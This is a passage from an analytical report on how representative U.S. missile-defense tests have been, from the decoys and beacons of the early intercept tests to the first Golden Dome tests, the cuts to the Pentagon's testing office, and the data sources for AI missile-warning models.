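6 × (1.7 / 2.2)² ≈ 3.6

times as bright as the warhead. The same rule gives a diameter of about 0.9 meters for a balloon that matches the warhead's brightness. That is a cheap and small object, which is why the critics thought it mattered so much.

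In IFT-3 the kill vehicle barely had to compare the objects. According to a Pentagon briefing that Wright and Gronlund cite, it first detected only the balloon and identified it as the balloon. It could do this because engineers had loaded reference data for each object before the flight, as in 1997. The planners also knew the time of day and the trajectories, which affect how warm an object is and which side of it faces the sensor. Wright and Gronlund noted that the reference data might be valid only for a test at that time of day and on those trajectories.

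The failed balloon in July 2000 briefly exposed this dependence on prior knowledge. Ronald Kadish, who headed the missile-defense organization, learned of the failure while a television crew was filming him. "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," he said, adding that this was an unexpected problem for the system. The kill vehicle never separated from its rocket, so the flight did not test whether its software could handle the altered decoy.

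### A beacon in place of a radar

The targets in these tests also carried equipment that an enemy's warhead would not. An interceptor has to reach the right part of space before it can use its own sensor. The finished system would plan the interception using its own early-warning and high-resolution radars. In the early tests, the planning relied instead on satellite positioning data from the target, or on a test-range radar that tracked a transponder on the target, a beacon that replies to radar pulses.

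A beacon makes tracking much easier because its reply has to survive only the return journey. The strength of an ordinary radar echo falls with the fourth power of the distance R, since the pulse spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back:

echo ∝ 1/R⁴, beacon reply ∝ 1/R²

When the distance to the target doubles, the radar echo falls to one-sixteenth of its strength, but the reply from a beacon on the target falls only to a quarter. The beacon therefore gave planners a good estimate of the target's path, which they used to send the interceptor toward it. The kill vehicle then used its own infrared sensor for the final approach.

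The Bangor Daily News' *Rigged ABM tests*, a commentary on the July 2001 test, went further and claimed that the beacon's signals helped the interceptor tell the target from the decoy. This could be indirectly true. The beacon was on the warhead, so a plan based on its signals pointed to the warhead rather than just to the group of objects. If the plan was accurate to 100 meters and the balloon appeared a kilometer away, for example, position alone could have identified the warhead. Wright and Gronlund seem to allow for this when they describe the target as one the kill vehicle could readily identify, or that "has been identified for it". But the beacon's known use was to plan the interception, and no investigator has shown that the kill vehicle used it to choose between objects.

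The Pentagon said it needed the beacon because it had not yet developed a key radar, which was a fair reason in 1999. In the tests, the targets flew away from the early-warning radar, whereas real missiles would approach it. Philip Coyle, who directed the Pentagon's testing office until 2001, accepted that the early system was incomplete but recommended changing the trajectories or moving the stand-in radars so that the system could do its own tracking.

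The newspaper's charges that the test was rigged and that the Pentagon concealed the beacon do not hold up well. The Welch panel had said in 1999 that IFT-3 and IFT-4 would rely heavily on the test range's radars and equipment. Coyle's report, which described the use of a transponder, became public on June 26, 2001, 18 days before the test. The newspaper itself wrote that the defense committees in Congress knew about the beacon. It also wrote that the target came from the Marshall Islands, when it was the interceptor that did.

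Two tests in 2000 failed even with the beacon. The tests were unrepresentative because the beacon did a job that the system's radars would have to do in a war, under worse conditions. Television viewers who saw the cheering after the July 2001 hit would have learned this only from a technical report or a trade newsletter.

### Coyle's assessment

Coyle completed his report in August 2000 to inform President Bill Clinton's decision on whether to begin deployment. By then, the program had achieved one of the two hits it needed. The Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology* (2001) reproduces long extracts from the report. Coyle accepted that the kill vehicle had discriminated successfully in IFT-3 but called the demonstration modest, even compared with the simple countermeasures specified in the contract. He wanted the program to stop using the large balloon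 because it "does not mimic in any way the current test RV" (reentry vehicle).

Coyle's main proposal was a "pop quiz", in which testers would release several decoys that imitated the warhead's radar signature without giving the radar detailed information about them beforehand. This would change the ratio described earlier, because a radar that could only match objects to data supplied in advance would probably fail. Coyle also wanted tests at different times of day and with several warheads and interceptors in flight at once.

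He also pointed out that the planners had not scheduled a test in which the defense had to launch an interceptor at a group of objects before its radars had worked out which was the warhead. He expected this to happen often in a real attack. The beacon made the gap easier to overlook because it let the testers know where the warhead was from the start.

Coyle partly agreed with the program's critics about how easily an enemy could defeat the system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Countermeasures* had argued in April 2000 that a country able to build a long-range missile could also disguise its warhead, for instance inside a balloon. Program officials replied that less advanced countries would build only simple targets. Coyle observed that the contract's definition of "unsophisticated" countermeasures excluded some that seemed simple to build, such as tumbling warheads and non-spherical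 balloons. If he was right, a contractor could meet the requirement in full and still build a system that an enemy with modest skills could defeat.

He was fairly generous about the people running the program. Boese recounts in *Missile Defense Program Under Excessive Pressure, Pentagon Report Says* that he had rated their work "excellent" in an annual report that February. He blamed the pressure to meet what he called an "artificial decision point". In August he gave the program office credit for delaying tests until it felt ready.

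In June 2000, a team set up by the missile-defense organization also recommended making future flights more challenging, though it saw no technical reason to change the schedule, according to the Arms Control Association. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment*, written after the fourth intercept test, called for realistic decoys and for tests in which the defense lacked full advance knowledge. It noted that the treaty then limiting missile defenses allowed both.

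On September 1, 2000, Clinton declined to authorize deployment, saying he did not have enough confidence in the technology. A week later, Congress learned from Coyle's testimony that his report existed. The Pentagon did not hand it over until May 31, 2001. It asked Congress to keep the report from the public, although it had never claimed that the report was classified, but members of Congress released it.

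### The harder decoys that never flew

Coyle expected balloons that matched parts of the warhead's signature to appear in IFT-9, late in fiscal year 2002. They did not. The program had flown IFT-6 as a repeat of the failed IFT-5, and then repeated it again as IFT-7, so it was two steps behind its target plan. On that reckoning, the harder balloons would have flown in IFT-11. But Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, lists no IFT-11 among the intercept tests. His history gives the following picture of the nine hits he counts through 2018, leaving out the rocket stage:

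| Successful test | Decoys released with the warhead |
|---|---|
| IFT-3 (1999) | One large balloon, about 6 times as bright |
| IFT-6 and IFT-7 (2001) | One large balloon, probably more than 3 times as bright |
| IFT-8 and IFT-9 (2002) | The same balloon and two small, dim ones |
| FTG-03A (2007) | None planned |
| FTG-05 (2008) | None, because the balloons failed to deploy |
| FTG-06B (2014) | Apparently two |
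| FTG-15 (2017) | Apparently one, much dimmer than the warhead |

Wright leaves out a 2006 test in which the interceptor struck a glancing blow that did not destroy the warhead. The Missile Defense Agency counts that test as a success.

The kill vehicle almost certainly did not choose its targets at random. Random choice would have had only a 1 in 768 chance of succeeding in all seven hits with decoys, even without counting the rocket stage. This weakens critics' suggestion that the hits were lucky. Their argument that the choices were easy is stronger, and the agency's own report to Congress on the 2014 test supports it by rating the difficulty of discrimination close to the minimum.

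The arrangement of the objects also made the test easier. Wright and Gronlund assumed that the sensor had a field of view one degree wide, which covers about 8.7 kilometers at a distance of 500 kilometers. Wright calculated that the objects in IFT-6 were too far apart to all fit in this field during the last 70 seconds if viewed from the side. Because an image from the kill vehicle shows them close together, he inferred that the rocket stage had released them almost in a line pointing at the kill vehicle. If they appeared about a kilometer apart, as Wright and Gronlund estimated, they could all have stayed in view until about eight seconds before impact. An enemy would have no reason to line them up this way, and if they were not lined up, the kill vehicle would have to swing its sensor back and forth to compare them.

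The warhead in the 2017 test also spun steadily, which gave the sensor a constant signal. A tumbling warhead flickers, which makes it harder to home in on. Early plans called for a tumbling warhead in several tests in 2001 and 2002, but Wright found that the program had still not flown one by 2018. Tumbling reduces a missile's accuracy, but Wright argued that this would hardly matter to North Korea, whose missiles were already inaccurate.

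President George W. Bush ordered deployment in December 2002, before the program had flown any of these harder targets. Thomas Christie, who had succeeded Coyle at the testing office, wrote in an annual assessment that the system "has yet to demonstrate significant operational capability", according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Systems Not Ready for Action, Pentagon Says*. GAO found in February 2004 that the Missile Defense Agency was addressing most of Coyle's 50 recommendations. But following the ones about realistic decoys would have raised the risk of a failed test the most, and later flights show little sign that the agency did so. Wright reports that the testing office's *2014 Assessment of the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* (2015) recorded no complex countermeasures in any test from 2010 to 2014.

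The decoys also became harder for outsiders to check after the agency decided in 2002 to classify information about future intercept tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned that this would make the agency's claims nearly impossible to verify. The agency had a real reason for secrecy, since an enemy could learn something from a detailed list of decoys. But Wright had to work out what flew in 2014 and 2017 mostly from videos that Raytheon and the agency had released. He could count points of light in them but not measure how closely a decoy resembled the warhead across the sensor's different bands.

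### Simulations in place of harder flights

The Welch panel warned in 1999 that the flight tests would be a weak check on the program's simulations, because all the tests from IFT-7 to IFT-13 would follow the same geometry. Engineers would have measurements from only one set of angles and speeds and would need to extrapolate to the rest. Wright and Gronlund later estimated that the closing speeds in the early tests were as little as half those of a real interception. At double the speed, a kill vehicle that detects objects at the same distance has half as long to choose between them.

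When Coyle reviewed the simulations in 2000, one was too immature to give reliable estimates, and the contractor had not finished another that was supposed to show whether the system could defend all 50 states. Coyle could not satisfactorily assess that ability, which was the system's central requirement. He thought the delays in simulation and ground testing might matter more than the delayed flight tests, which attracted more attention.

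GAO continued to raise this problem after deployment. The title of a March 2009 report, listed in GAO's *Space-related Reports*, describes missile-defense production and fielding as continuing "with Less Testing and Validation Than Planned". In 2023 GAO called the Missile Defense Agency's failure to fly all its planned tests a long-standing issue (Breaking Defense, 2023). Each canceled or postponed flight deprives engineers of measurements they could use to check a simulation.

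Much of Coyle's criticism still applied a quarter-century later, as the American Physical Society's findings on sunlit targets and unvalidated threat models show. Engineers could check a simulated decoy against flight data only if they had flown a similar one. No successful interception with public brightness estimates had included the decoys most like a warhead.

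## Golden Dome's first tests and the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a shield against every kind of missile attack, whether from North Korea, Russia or China. The program, now called Golden Dome, would link existing defenses with thousands of new satellites carrying sensors and interceptors. Trump said it would protect the country "close to 100%". Golden Dome's first large tests became public in the summer of 2026, about a year after the Pentagon ordered deep cuts to the office that independently reviews weapon tests.

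### Two accounts of the first tests

On June 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that Golden Dome's first milestone test had been a "full mission success" and that he had watched it himself. He wrote that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had found, targeted and destroyed "a multitude of incoming threats" without human direction, NDTV Profit (2026) reported. The targets were drones and cruise missiles. The defenders used directed energy, meaning weapons such as lasers that damage a target with a beam instead of a projectile.

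In August General Michael Guetlein, Golden Dome's director, disclosed two large tests, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and called them very promising. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), his deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said later that month that planners had designed the tests to validate software and "sensor-to-shooter linkages", the connections that carry a target's position from the sensor that found it to a weapon that can reach it. Gibson also said that the tests had covered the largest ranges so far.

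Hegseth probably watched the White Sands test, although the officers' reported remarks do not confirm it. The two accounts are compatible, since a weapon that hits a drone must have received the drone's position in time. Gibson described what the tests were for, but in his published remarks he did not say how well the software performed. Hegseth claimed much more, writing that Trump was making Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative a reality and that Golden Dome was "real, powerful, and on track".

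Mullick (2026) reported in *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* that the two companies had also completed ground tests of parts of the system by August.

### How many targets make a "full mission success"

The public knows the kinds of targets in the June test, the site of one test and the general purpose of both. Officials' reported statements do not include the number of targets, their speeds and routes, how many shots the defenders fired, whether the defenders knew beforehand what was coming, or the standard for success. "Full mission success" therefore has the same weakness as the undefined "success" and "excellent" in the 1997 sensor reports, because a reader can't tell what would have counted as failure.

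The missing number of targets matters even if Hegseth was right that the system defeated every one. Suppose a defense destroys each target with probability p, and that the outcomes are independent. It will destroy all n targets with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a rough lower limit on the success rates that are compatible with a perfect score:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For five targets the limit is 55 percent, so a defense that misses almost half the time could still hit all five. For 20 targets it is 86 percent. Showing a success rate of at least 99 percent, which is one reading of Trump's "close to 100%", would take about 300 targets without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to similar targets in similar conditions.

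No source has shown that anyone rigged these tests, but an outsider could not tell if someone had, because neither the test plan nor a list of the equipment on the targets is public.

Some evidence counts against rigging. The program invited industry to watch, including vendors whose products were not yet part of any official program, and a competitor's engineers might notice a crude trick. But those vendors want contracts from the office that invited them, so they have little reason to complain in public.

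There are also signs that Golden Dome contractors can fail a test. Late in 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from a competition to build software for managing satellite-based interceptors. They had done poorly in a first stage, which tested components of future prototypes, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary, *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. The Pentagon also removed two companies from a contest to develop technology for launching the interceptors from spacecraft. If the sources are right, the program was willing to reject work by one of its most prominent contractors. This is only weak evidence about the June test, though, because it is much easier for a program office to reject one of several competitors than to announce that its first milestone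 test failed.

### Cruise missiles are not warheads

A cruise missile flies through the atmosphere like a small aircraft. It can be hard to find because it flies low, but once a sensor has found it, the defense has far more time than it would against a ballistic missile's warhead. In round numbers, if a beam weapon had a range of 10 kilometers, a cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second would take 40 seconds to cover that distance, while a warhead falling at 7 kilometers per second would take about 1.4 seconds. The beam would also have to deliver more energy to the warhead, which has a heat shield to survive reentry.

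The decoys differ too, because a cheap drone sent ahead of an expensive cruise missile needs an engine and wings or rotors to stay in the air, while a balloon in space can keep pace with a warhead without them. Success against drones and cruise missiles is therefore no evidence that Golden Dome can pick out a warhead in the midcourse phase, the problem that the earlier intercept tests made easy. Hegseth did not claim that it was, but his comparison with Reagan's program could suggest it, since that program was about ballistic missiles.

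The software results could carry over better, since code that passes a target's position from one service's radar to another's launcher may be useful against many kinds of missile. However, if a sensor mistakes a decoy for a warhead, the code can't correct the error and will send the decoy's position to the interceptor.

All this concerns the test Hegseth described. Officials have said less about the targets in the other large test, which could have included ballistic missiles. Gibson said the office planned "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year and wanted to find out where the system fails. That is a good reason to test, but outsiders would learn from the tests only if the Pentagon published the failures.

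### The 2028 deadline

In May 2025 Trump promised that the military would field Golden Dome within three years. The goal for that date has since narrowed. On September 17 Guetlein described a first stage, due by 2028, that would deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike intended to kill America's leaders. It would rely largely on weapons and sensors the Pentagon already owns. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

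The later stage includes directed-energy weapons, the technology Hegseth celebrated in June. This may be consistent, because a short-range beam that can destroy a drone could be ready years before one that can destroy a ballistic missile. Still, the headline result of the first milestone test came partly from a technology that the program manager does not expect to rely on in 2028.

NDTV Profit also mentions a reported Pentagon plan to hold only a demonstration in ideal conditions by the end of 2028, a test that would be unrepresentative by design.

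Uncertain funding adds to the pressure. Guetlein warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress prioritized its funding (Novelly 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The administration wanted about $17.5 billion for the program in fiscal year 2027, including $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a party with a narrow majority pass spending without the other party's votes. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill contained less than $400 million (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). Further tests could go ahead only if the program received money for 2027, according to DefenseScoop.

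A public failure that summer would have been damaging, as a fourth miss would have been for the Army in 1984. Officials therefore had a motive to present the results favorably, but this is not evidence that they misrepresented anything.

### A shield without a public design

To judge whether a test was representative, outsiders have to know what the finished system is supposed to do. The Pentagon published the broad outlines of earlier missile defenses, going back to at least the Reagan years. It has refused to do so for Golden Dome, including how many interceptors it would have and whether they would be on land, at sea or in space, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*.

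The Pentagon says that adversaries want to exploit the program's breakthroughs and that secrecy protects America's advantages. This is a reasonable argument for withholding details such as a sensor's blind spots. It is less convincing for basic facts, partly because the Pentagon has published contract solicitations that give the speed of the space-based interceptors and the altitude at which they must strike.

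Congress knew little more in December 2025. Senator Angus King of Maine, the top minority member of the panel that oversees missile defense, said nobody had told him what technology the Pentagon would deploy or which parts of the country it would protect. Republican-led committees had also complained, although some leading Republicans said by then that they had enough information for the time being. The defense policy law that Trump signed that month requires an annual report covering a dozen questions about the program, including its cost and schedule. In June 2026, Democrats on the House committee still objected that they had no detailed plan.

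### What the testing office is supposed to do

Keeping information from the public would matter less if an independent reviewer could see everything and report on it. Congress created the testing office in 1983 for roughly that purpose, after scandals over the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's failed tests.

The office's director is a civilian who answers to the defense secretary and to Congress. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the military services and the Missile Defense Agency must give the director their test results and access to their records, including simulation data. Under the U.S. Code, the director can also require that observers attend a test and the preparation for it. That would let the office see, for example, what equipment technicians put on a target. A contractor that helped develop a weapon may not help set the criteria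 for evaluating it in operational tests, which examine how a weapon would perform in realistic use.

The director can advise on developmental tests, which engineers use to improve a design, but cannot be given responsibility for them. Gibson's description of the first Golden Dome tests makes them sound more like developmental tests than final ones, so the office might have had only a small part in them even with a full staff. His published remarks mention observers from the military and industry but not the testing office.

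The director must also send Congress a report each year by January 31. The office's public assessments have been especially valuable for missile defense. In 2000 its director told Congress that a decoy in the intercept tests did not resemble the warhead at all.

### From 126 posts to 30

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor staff support within seven days. Published figures for the size of the cut vary because they count different things:

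| Staff | Before | Ordered level | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts, as widely reported | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown by area | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Civilians in place | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilians and military personnel in place | 94 | 45 | 52% |

Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the figures for people in place, and GAO's audit of the reorganization, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), gives the breakdown by area. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the cut at about 74 percent of the staff and almost 80 percent of the budget. By each of these counts, the office lost at least half its people.

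Some posts later returned, and GAO counted 45 civilian posts in January 2026. Over the same period, the number of weapon programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. The number of programs per civilian post, a crude measure of workload, was 3.0 before the cut, 5.8 at the ordered level and 3.8 after the partial recovery. Some programs left the list because they had finished their tests or because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, not because of the cut.

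Under the order, the office closed the directorate that had handled missile defense, space and computer networks, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The work has probably moved to a new area for space and strategic warfare. GAO's breakdown shows 14 posts in that field before the cut, three in June 2025 and nine in January 2026. Land warfare recovered less, going from 19 posts to four and then to five.

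The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, stores the office's raw test data. When work on its contract stopped, the office's staff had trouble getting the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programs, and without such a room a reviewer can't do much on a program as secret as Golden Dome.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programs to assess, some outside their expertise. They feared that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO described this as a risk and did not identify a case where it had already happened. It also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

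### The reports behind a login

On July 30, 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Pentagon identity card, which requires an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). At her nomination hearing the year before, Henninger had replied "To the maximum extent possible" when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible.

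The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This concern has some merit. A report that a radar works poorly in rain may be harmless alone, but more useful to an enemy who also has a report giving the radar's location. AI makes such combinations easier to find.

The argument is much weaker for old reports than for new ones. Foreign governments have had up to 25 years to copy the old ones, and the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has since put an archive online, along with the office's lists of programs (POGO, 2026). Restricting them now inconveniences American readers more than foreign intelligence services. A future report could contain something no adversary has seen, but its writers could leave out the sensitive passages, as they have always had to do in an unclassified document.

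Officials had limited public access to the reports before. They briefly took them offline after the September 11, 2001, attacks but still gave printed copies to news organizations. In January 2022 the office left more than 20 programs out of its public report and put them in a restricted version for Congress (Defense News, *Censoring weapons tests risks troops’ lives, says Warren*, 2022). Congress responded that year by changing the law so that a director who sends it a restricted report, even an unclassified one, must also send a version without those restrictions.

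That provision guarantees an unclassified version only to Congress. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight argues that a 2011 law gives the public access too, by requiring the Pentagon to post its unclassified reports to Congress online. In its published explanation, the Pentagon does not address his point and says only that authorized people can still read the reports.

### Savings, speed and what they might cost

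In his memorandum, Hegseth justified the staff cut mainly on grounds of efficiency. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he promised savings of more than $300 million a year. By May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to support the reorganization, according to Warren's office.

The cut would save $3 billion over ten years, about 1.6 percent of the $185 billion that Guetlein expects Golden Dome to cost through 2035. If a fully staffed office prevented that much waste in Golden Dome alone, the cut would save nothing. Nobody has shown that the office would prevent that much, but its work on other programs would add to the benefit.

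The more serious argument for the cuts is speed. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was accepting more mistakes in buying weapons so that troops would have them sooner. Operational tests take time, and an imperfect defense available now may protect people better than a perfect one that arrives ten years late. DefenseScoop reported in 2025 that the Pentagon's spokesman also presented the cut as a way to place "greater trust" in the commands that will use the weapons.

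The critics' best reply is that fielding a weapon early is different from fielding it without knowing its faults. Commanders can often work around a documented fault. An undocumented one could be especially dangerous in missile defense, because a president who believes the shield works might take risks in a crisis that a better-informed president would avoid. Warren's letter also cites GAO's advice to involve testers early, when faults are cheaper to fix. If that advice is sound, an office with too few testers could slow a program down.

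Some critics allege a worse motive. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which opposes Golden Dome, said in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) that officials know Golden Dome's space-based interceptors will not perform well in real tests, and he called the timing of the cuts suspicious. The cuts came in the same month that Trump announced the shield's design. But the memorandum covers the testing of every kind of weapon and does not mention Golden Dome, and Murphy offered no evidence of what officials believe.

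### What Congress has done

In December 2025 Congress required the defense secretary to request enough money for the testing office to carry out its duties. Instructions accompanying a later spending law gave the office 60 days to explain how the reorganization had affected testing, and it had missed that deadline by May 2026. In August Warren and Representative Donald Norcross of New Jersey, both Democrats, urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. They also sent him 26 questions, including one about the risks he was accepting in missile defense, and requested answers by August 26.

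GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should spell out the office's authority over programs on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 of these programs in February 2026, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid realistic tests.

The director's next annual report is due in January 2027, when Democrats will take control of Congress. Even if the Pentagon doesn't post the report on its public website, the law entitles Congress to a version without restrictions. Members could publish that version themselves, as they did in 2001 with the office's assessment of the midcourse system.

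## What data AI missile-warning models learn from

A kill vehicle chooses among objects in space, but a warning model does much of its work while a missile's engines are still burning. The easy decoys and helpful beacons used in intercept tests therefore don't necessarily distort what the warning model learns. The effect of test data on warning depends on how much warning systems rely on trained models and which recordings those models learn from.

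### In use, in development and promised

No public source appears to confirm that the United States already relies on a trained model to decide whether someone has launched a missile. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and says AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

Missile warning is semi-automated at the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado, which operates the main warning satellites. An alarm sounds when the system detects a missile. A crew of about half a dozen then tracks it, verifies the data and passes the warning on, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor* (2025).

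The squadron accepted new data-processing software on September 23, 2025, as part of a ground system called FORGE. Space Operations Command (2025) credited the software with greater speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. Programmers can achieve all three without machine learning, so these improvements are not evidence that a trained model is in use.

Other projects are still in development. *Next Generation OPIR*, the commercial site HigherGov's summary of a budget line for new infrared satellites, describes work to combine data from current satellites and newer sensors. The developers want to use machine learning to reduce operators' workload, and they coordinate their research with the Missile Defense Agency and other organizations.

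In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited bids for AI software to identify space and missile threats. It said existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep threat models current, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The new software should combine video, satellite imagery, radar data and intelligence reports, and show results within five seconds of receiving the data. Each alert would include a confidence score and could go to analysts or directly to automated systems. Bids were due on September 24, so crews did not yet have this tool.

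Much of the rest describes how organizations intend to use AI. *The Guardian's Edge*, from Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, gives the example of an AI tool that "could" help a warning unit instantly determine what type of missile it is tracking. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* says the company wants the Next Generation Interceptor, a planned addition to the midcourse defense, to refine its guidance from flight and sensor data. The interceptor isn't a warning system, but it would learn directly from the kind of flights that earlier programs made too easy.

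Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, has made the firmest promise to use AI. Its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in 2025 that it "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). Cotton also wrote of bridging "the gap" toward adopting them in nuclear systems, which suggests much of the work remained. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" with new technology, partly because agencies keep intelligence data to themselves.

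Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" presumably includes warning. A person can reject a model's alert, but has little chance of finding out within a few minutes what data the model learned from. The defense law for fiscal year 2025, which Hays also quotes, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Its examples cover weapons, the validation of orders and the human actions needed to carry them out, but not warning data.

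The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* claims that the military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict a nuclear launch before it happens. Such a model would have to learn from signs of preparation instead of exhaust plumes. It would have even fewer real examples, because nobody has observed a country preparing a large nuclear attack and then carrying it out.

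Much less is public about other countries. Gebara (2026) told Congress in written testimony that China was shifting toward a posture of launching its own missiles on warning of an attack. That posture would give China a strong reason to process sensor data quickly, but it doesn't show that China uses machine learning to do so.

### What the satellites have recorded

The United States has watched for missile launches from space since 1970, when it launched the first Defense Support Program satellite. The Space Force retired the last two of these satellites in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), does some processing on board but also sends the raw data to the ground, according to a U.S. Department of Defense (2023) fact sheet. If the Space Force keeps the raw data, engineers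 can reanalyze a launch from scratch years later. The scientists who reviewed the 1997 sensor test for the Pentagon had no raw data from that test.

Several organizations have published counts of the launches these systems observe:

| Period | Whose count | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| One year, in an older estimate | Lockheed Martin | More than 1,000 ballistic missile launches worldwide |
| 2024 | 11th Space Warning Squadron | About 2,700 missile launches |
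| Two years to July 2025 | Mission Delta 4, the squadron's parent unit | Thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events |
| Iran's attack of April 2024 | Mission Delta 4 | More than 150 missiles |
| Iran's attack of October 2024 | Mission Delta 4 | Nearly 200 missiles |

The Lockheed Martin estimate, quoted in Futurism, came from an executive responsible for the company's infrared satellite work, who had an interest in presenting the threat as large. The squadron's figure appeared in an article about an award it had won. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports the two-year totals, and *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) gives the numbers for the two attacks. The figures were published without counting rules, so they may not measure the same thing. For example, one count might include short-range missiles that another leaves out.

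The squadron's total averages one launch about every three hours. The archive is large, but roughly 350 of its 2,700 launches, or 13 percent, were similar missiles that Iran fired in two attacks.

The squadron's alarms rang 300 times during the April attack, about twice Ayre's minimum count of missiles. The alarms went off at two operations centers, so the total may count many missiles twice. Whatever the reason, a developer could not treat each alarm as one correctly labeled launch.

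The satellites also record explosions, fires and plane crashes. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* puts the number of such non-missile events at thousands a year. A model needs examples of these events as much as examples of launches, because it learns from them what not to report.

Radar recordings become more important once a missile's engines stop. According to a U.S. Air Force directive, Mission Delta 4 has seven ground-based radars that can track thousands of threatening and harmless objects, including satellites. But a radar can't detect a missile that is still below its horizon or behind a mountain. After the October attack, Iran and the United States put the number of missiles at 200, while Israel counted 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that 20 missiles may have failed before they climbed into view of Israel's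 radars, while American satellites detected all 200 soon after launch. If so, the training data for a model that learned only from the radar recordings would not include the missiles that failed early.

The satellites' long record is also less uniform than it looks, because the sensors keep changing. GAO describes plans for warning satellites in low orbit that will work alongside new ones at higher altitudes. An object's signal weakens with the square of its distance, so a sensor 1,000 kilometers from a plume receives about

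(36,000 / 1,000)² ≈ 1,300

times as strong a signal as one 36,000 kilometers away. Engineers can correct for that with simple arithmetic. The new satellites will also see plumes from other angles and against other backgrounds, though, and adjusting old recordings for those differences takes a simulation.

Some useful recordings never reach the developers. Devin Elder, a manager at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, said in March 2026 that agencies with relevant sensors often don't want to share their raw data, partly because of classification (ISS Tracker, *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset*, 2026). Elder has a commercial reason to want more sharing, because companies like his combine such datasets for the government, but Correll made a similar complaint.

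### Test flights, catalogs, simulations and exercises

Staged flights provide the most reliable labels, but there are few of them. Late in 2025, the military launched a Minuteman III from Vandenberg, the third test of that missile there that year, according to Noozhawk's *ICBM Test Launch Marks 60th Mission of 2025 from Vandenberg SFB* (2025). It was also the base's 60th mission of the year, and most of the others were probably space launches. Space launches are useful too, because a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a long-range missile in its first minutes. Neither kind of flight shows how a Russian or Chinese missile looks, or how several missiles look in flight together.

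Developers can use signature libraries for data on foreign weapons. According to CSIS, the National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalog of the infrared and other electromagnetic signatures of aircraft, missiles and other military hardware around the world. A catalog like this could provide reference data or labels. It covers weapons that someone has observed or analyzed, so it is least helpful against a new missile or one that an enemy has deliberately hidden.

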